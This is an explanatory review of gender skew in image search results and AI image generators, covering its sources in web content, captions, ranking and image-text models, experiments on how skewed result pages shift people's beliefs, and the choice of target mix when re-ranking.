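The gender makeup of the workforce explains much of the difference in image search results between occupations. Results for "nurse" show mostly women because most nurses are women. The workforce can explain a mismatch between an occupation's results and its current makeup only through delay. Photographs stay online for years, so a profession that women entered recently may still look as it did a decade ago. Dash (2023) calls this historical bias in *Fairness in Image Search*, a review of the problem.

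### Why can't an audit divide the blame?

Outside auditors can see only the results page, not the images the engine left out, the click records or the ranking scores. Kay and colleagues say they do not address whether the skew they found comes from web pages or from Google's ranking.

The difficulty is easy to see if each stage multiplies the number of women per man:

women per man in the results = women per man in the job × supply × description × ranking

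A factor of 1 means the stage adds no skew, and "ranking" covers both clicks and what the model has learned. For an evenly split job in 2013, Kay and colleagues estimated 0.77 women per man in the results, so the last three factors multiply to 0.77. A web with 0.77 women per man and a neutral engine would produce that figure, but so would a web with 0.6 women per man and an engine that favours women by a factor of 1.28. The audit's number is therefore the same whether the engine passes on the web's skew or corrects part of it.

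According to Dash, Google has said that its results mirror what is online and how often it appears. It was responding to a complaint about 2016 searches in which "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned smiling young people with sports equipment. The complaint was about race and one particular phrase, and Google's answer does not show how much its ranking adds to the skew.

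### Which pictures are online?

Guilbeault and colleagues sorted Google image results from August 2020 by source and found that they came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. They suggest that the skew comes partly from what people choose to put on their blogs, and partly from the news that audiences read and the pictures that customers buy. They also expect a preference for familiar, typical examples to play a role. These remain suggestions, because the ranking of sources doesn't show whether blogs are more skewed than stock agencies.

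The nearest thing to a count of the web's pictures of people is an audit of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images and their alt text, taken from an archive of web pages. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find and label every person in it who was large enough to classify, about 200 million people in 108 million images. Some 42% were men and 35% were women, and the software could not assign the rest to either group. Women were therefore about 45% of those with a clear label. (The classifier was right on 90% to 97% of people in three test sets.)

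That is close to the 43% women that Guilbeault and colleagues found on Google for the average word for a person, as expected if the engine mostly passes on what it finds. But this is weak evidence, because the collection includes every kind of picture with a person in it, and its builders had already filtered it for pictures that match their accompanying text. A word-by-word comparison would be much stronger evidence. Girrbach and colleagues calculated women's share of the pictures for 2,261 of the words in Guilbeault and colleagues' list, but they used the figures to study AI models and did not compare them with Google's results.

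#### Four professions on four sites

The skew depends heavily on the kind of site. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* searched for two mostly female and two mostly male professions on Twitter, the New York Times, Wikipedia and the stock agency Shutterstock. The researchers ran every query through Bing, restricted to one site at a time, and asked for up to 100 portrait photographs. Software labelled the gender of the person nearest the centre of each image. The table shows the percentage of women, averaged over the summers of 2018 and 2019.

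| Source | Librarian | Nurse | Computer programmer | Civil engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 79.0 | 89.3 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 51.0 |
| Bing, all sites | 77.0 | 90.5 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 55.4 |
| Twitter | 69.5 | 83.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 45.0 |
| New York Times | 45.5 | 57.5 | 14.9 | 39.1 | 39.3 |
| Wikipedia | 24.5 | 71.0 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.9 |
| Shutterstock | 74.0 | 98.5 | 34.0 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

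Because one engine fetched all the pictures, the large differences between the four sites probably come from the sites themselves. Women made up 2.5% of the civil engineers pictured on Wikipedia and 39.1% of those on the New York Times site. An engine with no preference for either gender could therefore change the mix by favouring some sites over others. A page of civil engineers drawn half from Wikipedia and half from Shutterstock would have about 15% women, which matches the workforce. If the engine ranked Wikipedia higher, the share would fall towards 2.5%.

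Shutterstock showed a higher share of women than the workforce in three of these four professions, and a share only five percentage points lower in the fourth, although stock photographs are often suspected of causing the skew. Wikipedia had the largest shortfall of women, which the researchers connect with the site's mostly male editors. Another likely reason is that Wikipedia's pictures of librarians often accompany biographies of notable people, many of them from periods when men held the well-known posts.

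The study also concludes that sites where people choose the pictures challenge stereotypes more than sites that sort them automatically, but this conclusion depends on a faulty score. The researchers gave a site credit for every point by which its pictures moved from the workforce figure in the direction of an even split, even when they went past it. Wikipedia's pictures of librarians scored 54.5 points because 24.5% showed women, compared with 79% in the workforce. The distance from an even split shrank by only 3.5 points, from 29 to 25.5. If the score counts only that reduction in distance, Wikipedia's average drops from 12.2 to about −0.5, which is below Twitter's 1.9. The New York Times still scores well, at about 19 instead of 20.9, but one newspaper isn't enough to support a general conclusion about human editors.

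The individual figures are also unstable. Women's share of Bing's images of computer programmers rose from 31% to 48% in a year, and their share of the New York Times' images of civil engineers fell from 47.6% to 30.6%. The researchers note that a discrepancy could come from the site's content, its editors, Bing's processing or the labelling software.

#### The words around the pictures

Much less is known about descriptions, although Google relies on them heavily. Girrbach and colleagues found that people who post pictures use different words for women and men. Among captions with some emotional tone, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Men's share of the pictures captioned with crime-related words was also 57% higher than their share of the collection. But the pictures themselves may differ, since a news photograph of an arrest would normally have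 a grim caption. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to compare captions for women and men doing the same thing, then see which pictures a search for the job title finds.

### Do users prefer pictures that fit the stereotype?

In their third study, Kay and colleagues varied the gender mix of image results to test whether people favour stereotypical ones. For each occupation, they built up to seven pages of eight pictures from the Google results of July 2013: all men, all women, an even split, Google's own mix, the workforce mix, and the reverse of each of the last two. To make a page with three women, they took the three highest-ranked women and the five highest-ranked men and kept them in Google's order. They used an uneven mix only if they had enough pictures to make its reverse too. Otherwise, women would have appeared more often on the pages for mostly female jobs,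 and people would have picked them more often there by chance alone.

The participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with a good record on the site. Each saw only one page of search results per occupation, so that nobody would notice the manipulation. They chose one picture to illustrate the occupation in an imaginary business presentation, rated from 1 to 5 how well the page matched the search term, and explained the rating.

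People tended to choose pictures of the gender that holds most of the jobs (p = 0.02). The analysis controlled for the earlier study's ratings of competence, sexiness and so on, so poorer pictures of the minority gender don't fully explain the preference. From the published coefficients, a picture of a man had about a 7% chance of selection if men were 10% of the occupation, and about a 14% chance if they were 90%. With eight pictures on the page, random choice would give 12.5%. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds of selection could plausibly have risen by as little as a tenth or as much as fourfold. How competent and how weird the person looked were much more certain predictors (both p < 0.0001).

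The ratings of whole pages followed the same pattern (p = 0.002). Let q be women's share of the occupation. The fitted model gives the advantage of an all-female page over an all-male one as

advantage in log-odds = −2.255 + 5.321 × q

This formula is for female participants, and men did not differ significantly from them. In an occupation with 10% women, the odds of a higher rating were about 5.6 times greater for the all-male page than for the all-female page. In one with 90% women, they were about 13 times greater for the all-female page. A more realistic change, replacing two of the eight men with women on a page for the occupation with 10% women, would cut the odds of a higher rating by about a third.

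Neither measure showed a general preference for men. For an evenly split occupation, people rated all-male and all-female pages about the same (p = 0.38).

#### From preference to ranking

This result suggests a feedback loop. People prefer the stereotypical picture and click on it, the engine treats the click as a sign of relevance and moves the picture up, and more people then see it. Kay and colleagues showed only the preference, because their participants did not use a live search engine and their choices did not affect any ranking. Inferring the feedback is reasonable because search engines do use clicks. People also click high-ranked results more often just because they are ranked high, which Dash lists as position bias, so a small early advantage could last even without further stereotyping.

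The click feedback loop fits only part of the pattern that audits have found. If users preferred to click on images of the majority gender, results would exaggerate the workforce's skew, as they did slightly in 2013. But that preference can't produce a shortfall of women in evenly split jobs, and it should have raised women's share in the most female jobs, where Pew Research Center's 2018 audit found the largest shortfall. It is therefore a poor explanation for the skew that remained by about 2020.

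Real clicks may also differ from the choices in the experiment. Kay and colleagues point out that some users may want caricatures, such as the sexualised construction workers, rather than accurate pictures for a business talk. Their clicks would worsen how women are portrayed without necessarily reducing how many women appear.

The experiment may be better evidence about the supply of images than about clicks. Bloggers, teachers and editors also choose one picture to illustrate a job before they publish. If they choose as the participants did, they add another copy of a stereotypical image to the web, and the search engine then indexes it.

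### What does an image-text model learn?

A search engine can also judge a picture from its pixels, with an image-text model. The model contains two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called a vector. The score for a picture v and a query c is the cosine similarity between their vectors:

S(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The score is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction, and the engine shows the pictures with the highest scores.

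An example with two-number vectors shows how gender can affect a picture's score. Suppose the first number measures how much a picture has to do with engineering and the second measures gender, positive for men and negative for women. A picture of a male engineer is (0.9, 0.3) and one of a female engineer is (0.9, −0.3). If the model represents the word "engineer" as (0.9, 0), both pictures score 0.95. If it represents the word as (0.9, 0.2), the man scores 0.99 and the woman 0.86, although both pictures show engineering equally well. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and none is labelled "gender", but the effect is the same.

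The model picks up that second number in training. It sees a large set of pictures with their captions, and its developers adjust it so that a caption scores higher with its own picture than with others. One common rule sets the error for each comparison to

max(0, margin − S(own picture, caption) + S(other picture, caption))

The training error is zero once the correct picture outscores the others by a set margin. If pictures captioned "engineer" show men more often than other pictures do, looking like a man helps tell them apart, so training moves the word closer to pictures of men, even if nobody intends it.

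#### Tests with gender-neutral queries

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested the models SCAN and CLIP. SCAN learns from the same kind of pictures it later searches, while CLIP is a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. For queries, they took captions from two standard research collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, and removed gendered words, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet".

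Among the top ten pictures that showed only men or only women, men were between 61% and 70%, depending on the model and the collection. For "a person is cooking", CLIP returned two pictures of women in ten. (The averages treat a query with no such pictures as balanced, so the share for the other queries is slightly higher.)

These figures measure the results against an even split rather than against the mix of pictures in the collections, so a model that drew at random from a mostly male collection would also look biased. Many of the neutral queries began as descriptions of men, and the correct result for those is still a picture of a man.

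Wang and colleagues ran a second test that supply doesn't affect, because it compares scores rather than numbers of pictures. They took the pictures that Google had returned for Kay and colleagues' occupations in 2013 and compared CLIP's average score for the men with its average score for the women. The gaps averaged 0.011 in either direction and were largest for jobs such as telemarketer, chemist and housekeeper. Whether 0.011 is enough to reorder a page depends on how close together the scores are. Some of the gap may be fair, since several of the pictures of women did not really show the job. The paper's two methods for correcting the models reduced the skew but did not remove it.

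Later tests found similar results. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found that CLIP recognised male lawyers significantly more accurately than female ones, but recognised legal secretaries of both genders well. CLIP's gender gap tended to be wider in male-dominated occupations. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart trained on different data, with prompts such as "Photo of a dentist". Its title gives an idea of the associations it found.

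#### How much comes from the training data?

OpenCLIP's developers had trained several models on LAION-400M, so Girrbach and colleagues could compare a model with its training data. For each of the 2,261 words, they calculated women's share of the pictures whose captions contain it, leaving out pictures that show both genders. They then measured whether the model places the word closer to pictures of women or of men. The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures represented women and men, so a linear fit accounts for 57% to 71% of the variation. Results were similar across 12 models.

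The paper summarises this as 60–70% of the models' gender bias being predictable from the data. The percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean which way, but not how strong the lean is. A model that doubled every skew in its data would still score 100%, because its skews would fit a straight line perfectly. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the bias is due to the data and how much to the model. The remaining 30–40% may include measurement noise as well as anything that training adds.

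A more direct test is to change the training data and retrain the model. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) did this and found that balanced data help but do not make the model's behaviour fair on their own. It also found that balancing works better from the start of training than as a later adjustment. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compared dozens of CLIP models that differ in size, design and training data, and its title names the data as the predictor of bias. However, that study measured which groups a model associates with pleasant or unpleasant things, not bias about jobs.

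None of these experiments tested Google Images. Google says it analyses pixels, but in its guide for website owners it doesn't explain how much weight this gets relative to the text on the page, the site's reputation or other factors. The tests show that a search engine relying on such a model would probably add its own skew.

### What do image generators show?

Image generators, which draw a new picture from a written prompt, learn from similar captioned pictures on the web. They have no results page, so clicks and site rankings don't come between the training data and the picture. Their output depends on what the model learned from the web's pictures and how developers then adjusted it.

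Contreras (2025) asked 13 commercial generators for images of people in 75 professions, without mentioning gender, in July and August 2025 (*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*). The table gives the percentage of men, with three generators singled out because their results differ so much.

| Professions | Men in the US workforce | All 13 generators | Runway Gen-4 | Google Imagen 4 Fast | Amazon Nova Canvas |
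|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 81.1 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 64.0 |
| Balanced | 49.8 | 68.3 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 44.0 |
| Mostly female | 17.0 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 |

Gen-4 exaggerated the gender skew in both male- and female-dominated occupations, Imagen 4 Fast came fairly close to the actual workforce, and Nova Canvas moved both groups towards an even split. Each figure for a single generator comes from only 24 or 25 pictures, so differences of ten points could be chance.

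Contreras concludes that image generators amplify stereotypes, and writes that in mostly female professions the share of men was about six points lower in the pictures than in the workforce. But the paper's averages for those professions show a higher share of men in the pictures (22.5%) than in the workforce (17.0%). Although that gap is not significant, men were over-represented in all three groups of professions, most of all in the balanced one. This looks more like general under-representation of women than exaggeration of stereotypes. The workforce figures also came from four language models that searched for official statistics, and software from Aymara, Contreras's company, wrote the prompts and labelled the pictures. A human checker agreed with 135 of 140 labels.

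Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model. In ten occupations where women have historically held most of the jobs, 57.6% of the pictures showed men, while men are about 19% of the workers on an unweighted average of the benchmarks. The three older versions showed teachers and social workers as mostly male. In the newest version, SD 3 Medium, men appeared in 45% of the pictures for these ten occupations, down from 66% in the previous version, SDXL, which was the most skewed of the four. For "scientist", between 1% and 18% of the pictures showed women, against a benchmark of 48%.

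DeepFace assigned the labels, and one author checked only 50 of them and agreed with 48. Errors at that rate could not produce a gap of nearly 40 points. The difference from Contreras's 22.5% more likely comes from the choice of occupations and prompts and from the generators, most of which are newer commercial products.

Image generators from different companies can skew in opposite directions when the prompt doesn't mention a job. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men. If the web's pictures alone determined the gender mix, both models should skew the same way. Companies also choose which pictures to train on and how to tune the model. Contreras thinks Nova Canvas's balance most likely comes from a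 step after training, such as software that rewrites the user's prompt before the model generates an image.

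## Do skewed results change what people believe?

When researchers show people a gender-skewed page of pictures and question them straight afterwards, people's answers shift towards the gender balance in the pictures. The shift is small for occupations people already know, and larger for jobs they have never heard of and for the make-up of a parliament. Only one team questioned people again, after three days, and nobody has tested whether such pages influence the careers people choose.

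### What does "7%" mean?

The most quoted figure comes from the last of the four studies by Kay and colleagues. They asked US workers on Mechanical Turk what percentage of the people in a career are women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked what education is typical in the career, whether the field is growing and how prestigious it is. Two weeks later they invited the same people back. For each career, participants saw a page of pictures whose gender mix the researchers had set, then chose a picture and rated the page as in the third study. On the next screen, they answered the original four questions again.

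The team then fitted an equation that predicts the second answer from the first answer and the page:

second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the page

The 7% is the equation's last coefficient. If someone first guessed that 30% of the people in a job are women, the equation predicts a second guess of 33.2% after a page with 25% women and 36.7% after a page with 75% women. That 50-point difference between the pages changes the guess by 3.5 points. A switch from all men to all women would raise it by only seven points. The standard error is 0.024, so the true effect of a 50-point change probably lies between one and six points. Judging by the published degrees of freedom, the equation was fitted to roughly 200 pairs of answers.

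Both predicted guesses are above the original 30%, because people who answer an uncertain question twice tend to drift towards the middle. The equation predicts about 34% even if the page shows 30% women, and about 86% for someone who first said 90% and then saw a page with 90% women. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this drift would have looked like an effect of the pictures. Comparing people who saw different pages avoids this problem.

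The 7% is easy to misread, partly because Kay and colleagues describe it in two ways. Their introduction calls it the average shift in people's estimates, while their results section calls it the share of people's later opinion that the results page determined. Dash repeats the first version, that skewed results shift people's perceptions by 7%, as do Ulloa and colleagues. The university's press release, which the AI Incident Database reprints, is closer to the second version, attributing 7 percent of people's "second opinions" to the pictures.

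The pages that Google showed would have had a much smaller effect than seven points. Even for "CEO", where women's share of the 2013 results was 16 points below their share of the job, the equation predicts that correcting the gap would raise a viewer's estimate by only about one point.

### Jobs that people have never heard of

Most people already have an opinion about who becomes a nurse or an engineer, so Vlasceanu and Amodio chose four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). In February 2022 they asked 130 US participants whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, showed them a mock-up of a Google results page, and asked again. The pictures came from Google, but the researchers set the gender mix. Each participant saw 90% men for some jobs and an even split for the others, matching the mixes that searches for "person"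 had returned in countries with high and low gender inequality, respectively.

Participants then chose which gender was more likely to be hired, and picked between a male and a female applicant based on their photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured a woman. The last two rows are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming 260 answers for each kind of page.

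| Question | After a page with 10% women | After a page with 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? | 31% | 58% |
| Who is most likely to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
| Which applicant would you hire? | 39% | 64% |

Before they saw any pictures, participants tended to assume that the worker was a man. The balanced pages raised the share who answered "a woman" by about 19 points, while the mostly male pages made no significant difference. Most of the gap in the first row therefore arose because the balanced pages weakened that assumption.

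Two more experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, compared result pages that were 90% men with pages that were 70% women. In the first, the mostly male pages did push people's answers further towards men, by about 11 points, and the mostly female pages pushed them towards women by about 32. In the second, participants chose the female applicant about 33 points more often after seeing the mostly female pages than after the mostly male ones.

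These shifts can't be compared with the one Kay and colleagues found, though they look far larger, because the studies asked different questions. Kay and colleagues measured the change in people's estimates of the percentage of women, while Vlasceanu and Amodio asked for one of two answers and measured the percentage of people who switched. Someone whose estimate moved from 49% women to 51% would switch answers, but someone who moved from 10% to 40% would not.

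Participants also made the hiring choice with much less information than an employer would normally have. They had two photographs, an unfamiliar job title and the page they had just seen, but no qualifications to compare. Vlasceanu and Amodio calculate that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring passed through people's idea of the typical worker. They did not assign those ideas at random, so the pattern could also arise because people who have just said the typical worker is a man like to stay consistent when they hire.

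### Parliaments

Rohrbach and colleagues asked participants for percentages, which makes their results easier to compare with Kay's. They recruited 304 Americans and 303 Britons through Prolific, an online research panel, and asked them to estimate women's share of the seats in the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Participants then spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock-up of Google's results, in which women were either about half or about a tenth of the people shown.

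People who had seen the mostly male page underestimated women's share of the seats by 10.9 percentage points on average, while those who had seen the balanced page were almost exactly right. The change in estimates differed between the two groups by 11 points in the American sample and 12 in the British one.

In a second experiment, with 781 Americans, the team dropped the initial question because a first answer could anchor the second. The effect was the same size, at 11.5 points, so it is unlikely that people changed their answers merely because they were asked twice. A page that under-represented non-white politicians also lowered estimates of their share by 7.5 points.

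The mostly male page was much more lopsided than Google's real results, and the real results for the House did not differ significantly from its membership. The balanced page overstated women's share of the House, which was 29% at the time, yet people who saw it came away with an accurate belief. The team did not test a page that matched the real membership.

Rohrbach and colleagues also argue that lower estimates make women seem less electable. On a scale from −5 (women less electable) to +5 (women more electable), the indirect effect through the estimates was −0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to −0.03. That is less than 2% of the scale. There was a similarly small indirect effect on people's belief that the government listens to them. As in the hiring experiment, the team randomised the pages people saw but not the beliefs they formed, so the evidence for these indirect effects is weaker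 than the evidence that the pages changed the estimates.

#### Why is the effect bigger in some experiments?

The pages in the parliament experiment differed by 40 points and the estimates by about 11, or 0.28 points for each point on the page. That is four times Kay's 0.07. A simple model of how people combine old and new information makes sense of the difference:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × women's share of the page, where w = k / (N + k)

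Here k is the number of people on the page, and N is the number it would take to match the weight of the viewer's old opinion. With k = 8 and a weight of 0.07, N is about 106. With k = 9 and a weight of 0.28, it is about 23. For a job the viewer has never heard of, N is close to zero, so the viewer's opinion depends almost entirely on the page.

Nobody measured N, so the model only describes the results. It fits the idea that people hold firmer opinions about everyday jobs than about legislatures. But viewers may also have trusted the parliament page more because it seemed to show actual members, while a page of engineers may show models posing as engineers.

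### Live searches

The experiments above used pages that researchers had assembled. On 5 March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues had people search the live web instead. They recruited a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and ethnicity, and their main analysis covers 423 people. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group searched Google Images for pictures of occupations and uploaded one for each. Another did the same with written descriptions from Google News. The control group uploaded pictures or descriptions of unrelated things, such as an apple or a guitar.

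Each participant rated 22 occupations, chosen at random from 54 in science, technology and the arts, such as immunologist and dressmaker. After each upload, participants used a slider that ran from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they associated with the occupation. The control group's uploads were unrelated to the occupations. The researchers compared how far the answers were from zero in either direction.

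The associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups, and the text and control groups differed by only 0.001. If the slider stands for a percentage, 0.06 is three percentage points. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

A stronger gender association can be more accurate. About 87% of US registered nurses are women, which is −0.75 on this scale, so a participant who moved from −0.5 to −0.7 for "trained nurse" would have come closer to the truth. The experiment shows that image searches make people's associations more gendered, but it doesn't show whether those associations become less accurate.

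Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the gender of the uploads and the gender of the ratings correlated at 0.79 across occupations. Much of this correlation would exist even if the pictures had no influence, because someone who thinks of dressmakers as women will probably upload a picture of a woman and then rate the job as female. The same problem affects their finding that people who uploaded gendered pictures gave stronger ratings than people who uploaded gendered text (0.41 against 0.35), since people chose what to upload. The 0.06 gap between the randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem.

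### The dispute over implicit tests

After the searches, 405 participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which tries to measure associations that people may not report. Words appear on a screen, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In some rounds, one key stands for both "male" and "science" and the other for "female" and "liberal arts". In other rounds the pairs are swapped. The score compares the speeds:

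D = (average time with swapped pairs − average time with stereotypical pairs) / the person's standard deviation

A positive score means someone sorts faster when men are paired with science and women with liberal arts. Someone who takes 700 milliseconds with these stereotypical pairs and 800 with the swapped ones, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4.

All three groups had positive scores on average. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (p = 0.005), which in the example above would be about 28 milliseconds. The text group also scored 0.06 higher than the control group, but this could be chance (p = 0.24), and the 0.05 gap between the image and text groups was not significant either (p = 0.09). This is reasonable evidence that searching for pictures of occupations raised the score, but weak evidence that pictures raised it more than text did.

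Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. That difference is the only evidence in these experiments that an effect outlasts the session.

Psychologists disagree about how much such scores mean, partly because the same person can get quite different scores on different occasions. This matters less when comparing randomly assigned groups, since the variation does not favour one group over another, though it does make a real difference harder to detect.

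The other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a fast reaction on an implicit association test may reflect what someone knows about the world and not what they approve of or would act on. *The reliability of the gender Implicit Association Test (gIAT) for high-ability careers* (2024) re-analyzes earlier findings on 11 kinds of vocational interest. Women tended to score higher on social and artistic interests, and men on practical and engineering ones, by more than chance would explain. Someone who has noticed this pattern could pair women with the arts quickly without thinking them any worse at science. Twenty-two searches for occupations could also bring such pairings to mind for a while without changing anyone's views.

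Guilbeault and colleagues defend their choice of test by citing earlier research in which this version gave stable results over decades and predicted judgements and behaviour. They acknowledge that its scores were less stable than the slider ratings between their own two runs of the experiment. They call the implicit results "suggestive" and base their conclusions on the ratings.

### Ages and hiring

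Guilbeault and colleagues used the same 54 occupations to test beliefs about age on 10 November 2023, and published the results in 2025. Of the 459 Americans who finished, one group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in the job. The control group uploaded unrelated pictures before estimating the ages.

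People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Compared with the control group, however, estimates were 1.75 years lower after uploading a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after uploading a man's, which implies a gap of about 2.4 years. The published figures don't explain the discrepancy.

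The pictures don't account for all of the gap, because people who hadn't searched for occupations also linked women with youth. Control participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its average age to be 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. After adjusting for occupation and participant, the gap was 0.84 years wider in the image group. This difference is the better estimate of what the search added, although it still compares the gender shown in the images some people uploaded with the gender others had in mind.

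According to the paper's abstract, searching for images also amplifies bias in hiring preferences, but the main evidence is a pair of correlations within the control group. Those participants tended to name a higher ideal age for new recruits in occupations that they associated with men (r = 0.58) and in occupations for which the image group had uploaded more pictures of men (r = 0.45). The control group had not searched for pictures of occupations, so the correlations show that people prefer older recruits for male-typed jobs, but not that image search creates or strengthens that preference. The experiment with unfamiliar jobs is better evidence on hiring, although the choice it gave participants was artificial.

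### Do people feel that they belong?

Search results that show no women can make someone feel out of place in engineering, even if they know how many engineers are women. The second study in *An Image of Society* showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in the field. Both proportions affected the responses, as did the viewer's own gender and race.

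An average over all viewers can hide unequal effects. A page of results may affect the people it leaves out more than the people it mostly depicts. The other experiments mostly report one average effect, which is enough for a question about percentages. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that the pages' effect on beliefs about the typical worker did not depend on the participant's gender.

Of the outcomes researchers have measured, a sense of belonging in a field is probably the closest to career choice. But people report it just after seeing pictures of the field, and many other things affect whether they would apply for a job or enrol on a course.

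### Who notices the skew?

Viewers who recognise that a page of results is skewed could discount it. In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018), Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues start from the idea that making users aware of biased results could make search engines more transparent, and they examine how sexist attitudes relate to what users perceive. Ulloa and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results.

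If sexist attitudes make people less likely to notice skewed results, a plan that relies on users to spot the problem would work worst for those whose views the results confirm. But the evidence is a correlation between people's existing attitudes and what they noticed, so it doesn't show that sexism causes people to miss the skew. People who see nothing odd in a page of male surgeons may have met mostly male surgeons. The experiments on beliefs also did not compare people who noticed the skew with people who missed it, so it remains unclear how much protection noticing gives.

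### What happens outside the experiment?

Most of these participants saw only one page for each job, whereas ordinary users see many pages over the years. Kay and colleagues suggest that small shifts could add up, drawing on cultivation theory, a theory of how long-term exposure to television shapes people's view of the world.

The averaging model gives a rough idea of how far skewed results could move people's estimates. If each page had a weight of 0.07 and people forgot nothing, the gap between a person's estimate and the share shown on the pages would shrink to 0.93ⁿ of its original size after n pages, or about half after ten. The estimate could never move past the share shown. By 2020, women's share of the results for an evenly split job was perhaps six to eight points too low, so even endless exposure would lower an accurate estimate by at most six to eight points. A single page would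 lower it by about half a point with Kay's weight, or by two points with the weight from the parliament experiment. This limit applies to estimates of percentages, not to effects on belonging or hiring, where small differences in belief could have larger or smaller consequences.

In practice, people forget the images they see, and they also learn about occupations from colleagues, films and their own doctors. Searches for job titles are probably rare, judging by Gleason and colleagues' panel, but many people see the same photographs in articles and presentations.

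Paid participants also behave differently from ordinary users. They had to look at the page for 20 seconds, choose a picture from it or upload one, whereas someone looking for a photograph may barely glance at the rest of the results. Some will have guessed what the researchers wanted, especially when a question about gender came straight after a skewed page of faces. Kay and colleagues made guessing harder with a two-week wait and decoy questions, and they found the smallest effect on estimates. Guessing could have inflated the other results, but the studies also used different jobs, pages and questions.

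The strongest claim about harm is that skewed pictures steer women away from some careers and men away from others. Testing it would require following people long enough to see what they study and where they apply. None of these teams did that. Apart from the implicit test after three days, they took all their measurements in the same session in which they showed the pictures.

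## How can results be re-ranked, and what mix should they aim for?

A search engine can reduce the gender skew on a results page by re-ranking, which means reordering the pictures it has already retrieved. Most methods need a target mix of women and men. Choosing that mix is a question of values as well as engineering, and it can affect the page more than the choice of method does.

### Four possible targets

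Kay and colleagues set out three options without choosing between them. A search engine could keep or even exaggerate stereotypes, match the workforce's gender mix, or move towards an equal split. A fourth option is to set no target and rank by relevance alone. The table applies each option to two jobs from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures.

| Target | Women in 100 pictures of house painters | Women in 100 pictures of registered nurses |
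|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Fewer than 11 | More than 87 |
| Workforce | 11 | 87 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| Relevance alone | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

The case for the stereotype target is that users rate stereotypical pages more highly, and someone looking for one picture to illustrate a job would have more of the kind that people tend to choose. The target is also technically easy to reach, because pictures of the majority gender already look professional. An engine that tuned its ranking to user ratings could reach it without anyone deciding on it. Kay and colleagues warn that stereotypical pages could make people's ideas of an occupation less accurate over time and reinforce stereotypes that limit careers.

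Matching the gender mix of results to the workforce is arguably the most accurate option and would usually require the smallest change. Kay and colleagues expect it to have little effect on how good the results seem, provided the engine can find professional-looking pictures of the minority gender. But this approach needs a reliable workforce figure, which many search terms lack, and it reproduces today's imbalance in the pictures.

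An equal split needs no survey data and works the same way in every country. It also gives people a choice of pictures, whichever gender they want to show. Kay and colleagues predict that users would rate such pages lower at first, but that ratings might recover as people came to expect more equal numbers. They base this on cultivation theory and the small short-term effect they found, so it is speculative. They also think the minority gender would have to look as professional as the majority for a balanced page to seem as good.

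Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, choose an equal split for a different reason. They argue that matching the mix in the image collection, the obvious alternative in their field, would preserve whatever bias shaped the collection.

One argument for ranking by relevance alone is that someone who types "engineer" has asked for engineers, not a particular mix of people. Ranking this way also doesn't require guessing anyone's gender from a photograph. Kong and colleagues concede that under an equal split, two equally suitable photographs can rank far apart because of the gender of the person shown, which is unfair to whoever supplied the lower-ranked one.

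### Does balancing misinform?

An equal split in image results for house painters overstates women's share of the job by 39 percentage points, which misinforms people who treat the page as evidence about the job. How far it shifts their estimates depends on how much weight they give the page. With the weight of 0.07 from Kay and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the balanced page would put women's share about three points higher than people who saw an accurate one. With the 0.28 implied by the experiment on parliaments, the difference would be 11 points.

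Whether that makes their beliefs less accurate depends on what they believed before. Kay and colleagues' participants already had fairly accurate beliefs about occupations, so balanced pages would tend to move people like them away from the truth. In the parliament experiment, by contrast, the balanced page left people with an accurate belief. Balancing is therefore most likely to misinform people about familiar jobs, where a page also affects beliefs least.

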